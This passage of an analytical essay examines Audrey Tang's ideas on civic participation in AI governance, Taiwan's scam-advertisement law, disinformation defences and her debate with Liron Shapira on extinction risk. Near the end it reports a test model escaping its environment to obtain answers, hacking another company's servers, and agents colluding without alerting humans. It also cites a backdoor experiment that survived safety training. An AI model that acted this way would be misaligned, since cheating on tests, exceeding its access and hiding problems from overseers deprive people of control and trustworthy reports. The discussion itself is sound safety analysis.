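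Parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act that July, unanimously by Tang's account. The Act makes large platforms verify who places and pays for advertisements, and a platform that breaks its rules can share liability for victims' losses. The identity rule goes further than the proposed label, which would have let a scam run with a warning on it. The liability rule is close to what the participants asked for. The threat of fines seems to have made the slowdown unnecessary. Meta, which owns Facebook, complied after regulators warned of fines, according to Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation.

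The Act resembles the proposals, but that does not prove that the participants shaped it. Tang's November 2025 essay moves straight from the deliberation to the new laws. In the September answers, Tang adds that a Cabinet bill was already moving through government. The ministry had promised to respond to the participants but not to do what they said, and Tang now describes the participants' contribution as agenda-setting, scrutiny and legitimacy.

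She also reports a result that short accounts rarely mention. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points during the discussion, to 55.6 percent. The fall is good evidence that participants did more than confirm what they already believed. An opinion poll would have recorded only the initial figure of about 83 percent. Introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) says more generally that polls give only broad indications of what people would think of particular proposals.

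The low response rate is a weakness because the people who answered a government text about fraud may differ from the more than 99 percent who did not reply. They may trust the government more, or be more likely to have lost money to a scam. A lottery can balance the group by age and region, but it can't correct for these differences.

### Did the advertisements disappear?

The ministry's figures, which Tang gave in her September answers, show that scam advertisements impersonating celebrities fell from about 38,000 a week to 1,685. That is a drop of nearly 96 percent, close to the 94 percent within a year that she claimed at Oxford, four months after the November essay. But some 240 scam advertisements a day remained, so Tang was wrong to write in that essay that "By 2025, the scam ads were gone."

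The ministry's count covers only "regulated channels". A scammer who moves to a channel outside the rules, or stops using famous faces, is no longer counted but may still be stealing, so the figures can't show how much less money people lost.

Outside evidence points in the same direction but does not confirm the percentage. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Reuters cited Taiwanese officials as saying that scam advertisements dropped significantly once advertisers had to verify their identity, but this is the government's claim. A reporter's attempt to buy fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms was a better test. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Meta's system put two places off limits, Taiwan and Singapore, both of which require verification.

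Meta's internal documents help explain why. The company's analysts expected universal verification to reduce scam advertising significantly, but also to cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 percent of revenue. According to the Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's strategy was to put off verification unless new laws required it.

This makes the identity rule, backed by fines, the most likely main cause of the fall. Singapore's inclusion suggests that such a rule binds Meta wherever a government enforces it, whether or not a mini-public has asked for it. At Oxford, Tang said that the advertisements fell because "we gave people a voice" and denied that a smarter filter was responsible. But in September she listed the Act, a fraud-reporting platform, enforcement by platforms and AI scanning of advertisements, which is a kind of filter. The deliberation may still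 have helped legislators to pass a strict law without being accused of censorship, but nobody knows how they would have voted without it.

Part of the success may have come from shifting the problem to other countries. According to the Civic AI answers, Meta rerouted the blocked advertisements to nearby places without such rules, and Japan is now preparing similar legislation.

### The 6-Pack of Care

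Tang and Green have turned these lessons into a general design for AI, which they call Civic AI. It consists of many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. They call each one a Kami, after the spirits that belong to a particular river or grove in Japanese tradition. Tang's family runs one at home on its own hardware and chose its goal, "Sleep more, scroll less." Many such systems could still come into conflict, even if each is loyal. Tang calls preventing this conflict horizontal alignment, and making a single system loyal vertical alignment. She offers the 6-Pack for horizontal alignment.

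Tang and Green's *6-Pack of Care* gives six principles for such systems. A city could apply them to an assistant that helps place children in schools, the kind of public service Tang suggests starting with. Attentiveness would require the city to find out, before building anything, which families the current system overlooks. Responsibility would require a named official to answer for mistakes and a contract that states what would make the city pause the system. Competence would call for outside audits and a trial run alongside the old process, so that early errors hurt nobody. Responsiveness would mean that a parent who contests a placement can force a correction, with a public record of what went wrong. Solidarity would require open standards, so that the city can move its records to another supplier. Symbiosis would confine the assistant to school placements and require a plan for shutting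 it down.

Most of this comes from the American political theorist Joan Tronto. In 1990 she and Berenice Fisher divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person cared for responds. The first four principles follow those phases in order. Tronto later added "caring with", which corresponds to solidarity. Tang and Green add symbiosis as a limit on the whole, and say that the virtues are old and that their own contribution is the institutional mechanisms. By their own test, a principle is "decoration" if it does not change who can object, who must answer, what the system logs or what happens after a failure.

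Care seems an odd model for software because it usually describes close relationships, such as that of a nurse and a patient. The Civic AI answers present this closeness as an advantage. They argue that a Kami should have a narrow job, just as a carer looks after particular people, and should treat its own shutdown as success, because a good carer wants to become unnecessary. They concede that a narrow job can make a Kami insular and that willingness to be switched off can make it passive.

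There is little evidence for Civic AI in practice. At Oxford, Tang described two online sessions in which hundreds of AI agents, each representing a real person's views, deliberated with one another. She reported that 85 percent came to agree that AI should be aligned through democratic processes instead of fixed values. People who send an agent to a deliberation probably already like deliberation, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

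### Objections to public participation

Labs can ignore whatever the public tells them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions without political accountability, although 57 percent of Americans want immediate federal regulation. The trials support this, since OpenAI declined to be bound and Anthropic adopted one principle. Tang has described both companies as partners, but either can end the partnership whenever it wants.

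In her September answers Tang accepts that tools "change nothing" unless somebody in authority has agreed beforehand to respond. She also departs from her 2025 essay on where power lies, arguing that what matters most is who deploys a model, sets its rewards and hears appeals. A hospital or a city would not need a lab's permission to demand an audit trail, a second supplier and a right to leave. This makes her programme more practical, but it helps less with values that the lab has already trained into the model, which a hospital renting it may be unable to change.

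Governments can also consult people about the effects of AI and act through ordinary law. In May 2026, California opened a public consultation on how automation affects people's work. In a conversation published by SayIt (2026), Tang hoped the consultation would inform legal or economic responses to frontier labs.

Another difficulty is that people in many countries use the same model, while those consulted about it usually come from one country. About 1,000 Americans wrote the constitution in Anthropic's experiment, but people all over the world use Claude. In an article for Fortune (2023), Tang, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Andrew Sorota imagined a global assembly running alongside local ones. Their precedent was the Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined national panels, four panels of 200 randomly selected Europeans and a multilingual website with five million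 visitors. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an assembly representing humanity, independent of both labs and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly from capture, but no government would be obliged to carry out its decisions. Community-scale assistants avoid the problem where values can differ harmlessly from place to place, but not where one community's choice endangers another.

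Some questions need experts. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay by a supporter of citizens' assemblies, argues that defining their proper role requires separating several functions that people group together as AI governance. The Civic AI answers make one such separation, between facts and values. Evidence should settle whether a vaccine works, while the public can deliberate about what to do with the answer. They also propose that assemblies slowly set the limits and the conditions for a pause, and that systems then act quickly within them. This is sensible for a scam filter, where people can see the harm and say what they want done. It is harder for a new model whose abilities experts dispute, because citizens have to decide how much risk to accept before anyone can tell them how large the risk is.

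Public participation also cannot ensure that a model does what the public decided. Tang and Green say that Civic AI "does not solve the control problem from inside a frontier model". The control problem is how to keep a very capable system from pursuing aims of its own. They present their work as a complement to technical research, as does the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*. Even a constitution that everyone supported would need training that makes the model follow it, and tests that can detect when the model only appears to. Tang's recent idea of "reverse alignment" (Tang 2026, in *Platform Originals*) starts from people's ability to understand, question, change, repair and leave the systems around them. She would allow free experiment where mistakes are reversible, and require stricter testing and accountability otherwise. For example, a school can replace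 a bad enrolment assistant within a term, but it has no comparable remedy for a frontier model that escapes its developer's control.

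## How does Tang think societies should meet AI's dangers, from deepfakes to extinction?

Tang's answer to AI's dangers, from fake videos to human extinction, starts from a rule of computer security called "assume breach". Defenders assume that some attacks will succeed, so they try to notice damage early, contain it and repair it. Her ministry worked with the chipmaker TSMC on a security standard that treats every supplier as if it had already been hacked. She described it in January 2026 on Doom Debates, a podcast in which Liron Shapira questions guests about the risk of extinction from AI.

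She expects AI to bring periods when attack is easier than defence, in hacking and persuasion and perhaps in biology. The internet is a weak starting point because its early designers preferred protocols that spread quickly to secure ones, as she recalled in SayIt's *2026-07-29 NHK Interview* (2026). Her model of good preparation is public health. Taiwan began planning for the next epidemic right after SARS in 2003, and it reported seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. She wants societies to learn from AI's "small fires" in the same way, before a large one starts. This only works if societies can see and survive the early failures. That is a reasonable assumption for disinformation, but a much more doubtful one for an AI that can outthink its makers.

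### Disinformation and elections

"Humor over rumor" means answering a false story with a joke that travels faster. In February 2020 a rumour that mask factories were using up the raw material for toilet paper set off panic buying. The government replied with a cartoon of the premier wiggling his bottom, with the caption that everybody has only one, beside a table showing that the two products use different materials. Tang says the panic died down within a day or two. She saw humour work on vaccines too. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, she says that daily open data on which age groups preferred which brand turned a quarrel into a friendly contest, and everyone got some vaccine in the end. Alongside the jokes, a special law for the pandemic made it a crime to spread harmful falsehoods about the disease.

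"Prebunking" means warning people about a deception before they meet it. Well before the presidential election of January 2024, Tang had herself filmed as a deepfake, showed how easily anyone could make one, and told voters to expect more. Because Taiwan counts paper ballots by hand in public, supporters of rival parties could also film the count and answer claims of fraud with their own footage.

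The fakes did come. Microsoft's analysts reported that a group linked to China posted a fake recording of Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, endorsing a candidate, and that YouTube removed it before many people heard it. Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing opposed, won, but this is weak evidence for prebunking, because Lai had led most polls and YouTube's quick removal may explain why the recording failed. Experiments elsewhere suggest that prebunking has a small effect. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about common manipulation tricks, and the viewers became about 5 percent better at recognising them when tested within a day.

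The evidence is better for Cofacts, a g0v project on LINE, Taiwan's main messaging app. A user forwards a suspicious message to a chatbot, which looks for an existing answer. If it finds none, volunteers research the claim and write one. Outsiders can't read private chats, so Cofacts relies on recipients to report messages. Zhao and Naaman (2023), at Cornell Tech, compared Cofacts with professional fact-checkers and found the volunteers about as accurate and usually faster. Their comparison doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

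Some of Tang's measures are much simpler. Government text messages now come from the short number 111, so people can distrust texts from any other number that claim to be from an agency. This doesn't help against scammers who pose as a friend or a shop. Since 2019 the school curriculum has taught media "competence", in which pupils produce information, for example by measuring air quality and noise, as well as judging other people's. Taiwanese eighth-graders had the highest average score in the 2022 international study of civic knowledge, but their score was almost the same in 2016, so the new curriculum can't explain much of that result. Tang would also publicly score platforms on how quickly they fix a harm after it surfaces, as security researchers already do with software flaws, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

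Communications must also survive an attack. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taipei in August 2022, hackers flooded government websites and put insults on screens in shops and a railway station. Tang says in a transcript on Hugging Face that the digital ministry's new website went online in the same hour as China's military drill and "did not even go down for a second". Its files sat on shared global networks, including one that also stores pictures sold as crypto collectibles, so an attacker would have had to take down all of those too. Physical links are harder to protect. After one earthquake, Tang's deputy minister took satellite receivers to the affected area by helicopter. But when both undersea cables to the Matsu islands broke in February 2023, residents spent weeks on a slow backup link.

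Tang contrasts this approach with China's digital authoritarianism. She says China uses technology to make citizens transparent to the state, while Taiwan should use it to make the state transparent to citizens. The contrast is fair as a description of the two political systems, but it oversimplifies Taiwan's pandemic response, in which the government used mobile-phone signals to check that people in quarantine stayed at home. Tang also rejects the idea that a country must trade progress against safety, or health against the economy.

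### "Not a Number"

In 2023 Tang signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She has said she is proud of signing, but she wants the public rather than a handful of experts to help find and reduce the harms. She told Shapira that the world understood pandemics and nuclear war far better than AI, and that "mitigating" starts with "measuring".

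Shapira asks every guest for a "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Tang's is "Not a Number", which is what a computer returns when a calculation has no defined result. She treats risk as

risk = capability / visibility

Capability is rising fast. Visibility, or how well people can see what happens inside a model, is close to zero, so she says the calculation breaks down. She gives a range of 0 to 100 percent and calls the midpoint, 50 percent, "cosmetic". Dividing a positive number by almost zero gives an enormous result, not an undefined one, so the formula taken literally is more alarming than Tang's own conclusion. It makes more sense as a reminder that the same capability is more dangerous when nobody can inspect it.

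Her remedy is a different kind of model. Today's leading systems are mostly transformers, which compare each piece of a text with the others. Tang calls them wooden Trojan horses and wants a "glass horse" that people can see into. She favours designs that carry forward a memory of fixed size, as older recurrent networks did, and names Manifest AI's Power Retention as a candidate. In January she gave such designs about a fifty-fifty chance of matching the best models within two years. But a fixed-size memory is still a long list of numbers, and researchers struggled to interpret the older networks too.

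### Blended volition

Even a fully transparent AI would need good values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who helped popularise the fear of superintelligence, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, then act on the wishes they would all share. Tang prefers "coherent blended volition", a phrase the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used before her. Communities would help form the AI's values step by step, instead of leaving the AI to infer where their thinking would end up.

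She asks people to imagine that digital copies of everyone deliberate for billions of subjective years in five minutes of ordinary time and produce a complete set of moral answers. Even if the answers were right, living people would probably find them alien because they had no part in the deliberation. Shapira saw nothing wrong in principle with installing humanity's true values from above once someone had worked them out, but thought either method could succeed given enough time.

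Blending can preserve the ignorance and prejudice that extrapolation is meant to correct, a drawback Tang says little about. A blend of what communities wanted in 1800 would have included considerable support for slavery, and enslaved people would have had little say in it. Tang could answer that participation also changes people's views, as it did in the scam-advertisement deliberation. That gives us reason to hope that blending would lead to moral progress, but doesn't guarantee that it would.

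### The debate with Liron Shapira

Shapira argued that even under deep uncertainty, Tang must have some range in mind for the chance of doom, since an estimate below one in a million would clearly be wrong. Shapira's own range was 10 to 90 percent. Tang compared the question to a coin flipped into outer space and would not call even the one-in-a-million estimate wrong. Yet she put the chance of a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50 percent, saying its causes are easier to understand.

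I think few readers would side with her here.

A government deciding whether to pay for precautions has to treat the risk as either negligible or serious, and Tang treated it as serious when she signed the 2023 statement. The width of her range matters more for deciding how much to spend on studying the risk, where it supports her emphasis on measurement.

She also worries that people who believe in doom can bring it about by giving up. Shapira replied that fear could just as well make them fight. Tang partly agreed, saying that hope needs "the optimal amount of fear".

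They differed more deeply over speed. Shapira described a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that spends a week alone designing its successors and emerges 80 generations later. Tang accepted that such a runaway, known as a "foom", was plausible, and called herself a "foomer" but not a "doomer". She expects smaller accidents to come first and show people what to fix. She also thinks developers could use a very capable system for defence, for example to write software with a mathematical proof that nobody can hack it.

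She also replied with an analogy to farmers, who move thousands of times faster than rice grows and yet tend it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that crops domesticated humans. Shapira answered that people have altered their crops enormously and would drop the plants if they could print a better apple. The analogy seems to favour Shapira, because farmers tend rice in order to eat it, and a superintelligence may not need anything from people.

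Shapira worried mainly that there would be too little time for trial and error. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected human-level AI around 2032, and the United States had done little to prepare for another pandemic in the five years since COVID-19 arrived. Tang replied that an uncertain deadline is a reason to start today, which is true but doesn't show that the work would finish in time. She conceded that if people fail to switch to models they can inspect, "we're certainly doomed".

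An accident she later described in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) gives each of them some support. A model being tested at OpenAI escaped its test environment to find the answers and hacked into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of AI agents colluded, and none tried to alert a human. This was the kind of small fire that Tang had predicted. But such incidents teach little if the people who see them keep quiet. Models had cheated before, according to the report on the incident, and the problem surfaced only once an outside company suffered harm.

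### From an off switch to a slower pace

Shapira wanted governments to build an off switch into AI chips, in case they ever had to stop development together. Tang answered with the history of refrigerants. Scientists found that the chemicals in fridges were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. She said a campaign that led with "stop refrigeration" would have been defensible but unlikely to succeed, since no society gives up fridges once it has them. She would first measure the danger and develop alternatives, then set a date for ending the old technology.

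The analogy has two weaknesses. Shapira was asking for a switch that governments might never use, which is a smaller request than banning fridges. And Tang had pointed out earlier in the conversation that the protocol set its deadlines before replacements were on sale, so by the same logic governments could limit AI before a glass horse exists. When Shapira objected that experts measured the ozone threat in decades and the AI threat in years, Tang said the shorter timeline did not change the policy trade-off.

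Tang supports red lines, and signed an international call for them that the journalist Maria Ressa promoted. She would begin with small, local ones, such as rules against swarms of bots that fake public support, as practice for the treaties that larger dangers will require. Her reasoning is partly political. Before the attacks of September 11, stronger cockpit doors would have cost millions and led to a year in which "nothing happens", leaving politicians with little to show for the money. Tang therefore prefers measures that bring benefits every year, by reducing polarisation or fraud, and would avert extinction as a side effect.

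By September 2026 she was writing with more urgency. Her post of 15 September responded to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Tang called Coxon and other worried researchers friends, and compared them to the first row of a breakwater facing a giant wave. In the Chinese version, as reported by 林 (2026) in *AI 滅世在即？*, she says bluntly that at this rate they can't hold it back.

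Tang argued that the labs' voluntary pledges would not be enough, because whichever company stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. She wanted international cooperation on the pace of AI, with shared rules like the Montreal Protocol's. Until then, she thought people should use small models for everyday tasks, stay free to switch, and keep several humans in the conversation wherever AI works, so that anyone who spots a problem can start a pause. These habits are sensible, but they would hardly slow a race between frontier labs. People can also adopt them without believing that AI threatens extinction. Andrew Ng, whose software she recommended, said two days later that fears of extinction were more science fiction than science, according to *AI會毀滅人類？* (李, 2026).

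In an interview for Japanese television, SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets. She said uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating and should get the computing power that would otherwise go into the least understood systems. She also said irreversible harm is bad enough even if it stops short of extinction. If an attack destroyed video calls and shared documents, countries could not coordinate against the next pandemic, and one disaster would make others worse. She contrasted this with the Morris worm, a program that paralysed a sizeable share of the early internet in 1988 but left it able to recover.

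This is a real but partial change in her policy. In January she used the Montreal Protocol to argue against leading with a stop, and in September to argue for binding rules on speed. Moving computing power away from the most advanced systems would slow them down, whatever she calls it, and she no longer says the slowdown should wait for a more transparent design. She still gives no probability of doom and does not call for a general pause. Miotti (2026) goes further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calling for a ban without waiting for another warning shot. A pause may be more popular than Tang's fridge analogy suggests, since a poll cited by Austin found that 63 percent of Americans favour pausing AI development and data centre construction.

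In their September essay, Hélène Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI. They also offer an explanation for why rivals who all want to slow down keep racing. They compare these rivals to hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If one rival thinks the other will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which beats racing only when p is above three quarters. The rivals therefore need assurance more than coercion, and Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by a lab and apply its own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival government, but an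 assembly independent of both labs and states might.

The argument fails if a lead is worth more than they assume. If racing ahead of a rival that slows down were worth 5, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and trust would not help. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may see the contest that way. An assembly could try to change their minds, but its members would still depend on experts to tell them what was happening inside a data centre.

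### Local models and open weights

Tang regards concentrated power as a danger in itself, even if the AI obeys its owners. She compares using today's chatbots to the mainframe era, when people sat at terminals connected to somebody else's computer. She wants a repeat of the personal computer revolution, which Taiwan's manufacturers helped to bring about. Her example is a small safety model that OpenAI released with ROOST, a non-profit on whose board she sits. A community can run the model on its own machines to enforce its own written rules.

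Local control also matters for accuracy. Tang described a model that wrongly diagnosed malnutrition from patients' descriptions of how they felt, because its training data contained stereotypes about their culture instead of their experience. Tang told Time that if a community finds that a model harms it in this way, its members should be able to reach a rough consensus and have the model retrained.

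That requires open weights, the published parameters that anyone can download and modify. Taiwan has done this with TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, a government-funded project that gave Meta's open Llama models further training on Taiwanese material. The training data matters, as Taiwan saw in October 2023, when Academia Sinica, its national academy, released a model trained partly on data from China. When users asked about their national day, the model gave China's. The academy withdrew it within days.

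Developers can retrain Chinese models as well. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Running such a model locally also keeps users' data out of China, which the DeepSeek app does not. But open weights don't make a model's workings transparent, and retraining fixes only the faults that developers know to look for. Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers Tang calls friends, led a 2024 experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove harmful behaviour that the team had deliberately hidden in a model.

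Tang concedes that retraining can also serve bad ends, such as reversing a model's virtues. Nobody can recall a published model once thousands of people have copied it. Her rule about irreversible mistakes therefore implies that the most capable open models should face the strictest tests before release. A small translation model would pass easily, but a model that could help design a pathogen should not.

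Her optimism about openness is close to Vitalik Buterin's "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, which favours speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as vaccines and secure software. On Doom Debates Tang endorsed its emphasis on defence and decentralisation and said that her own 6-Pack of Care concentrates on democracy. Taiwan's fraud detection combines the two approaches. The public reports new kinds of scam, and an AI system trained on the reports finds repeats and has them taken down. Shapira replied that a hard hat won't save an island in a nuclear war or a struggle between superintelligences. The defenders in Tang's example can miss a few scams and learn from them by the next day, but they might not get a second try against an engineered pandemic.
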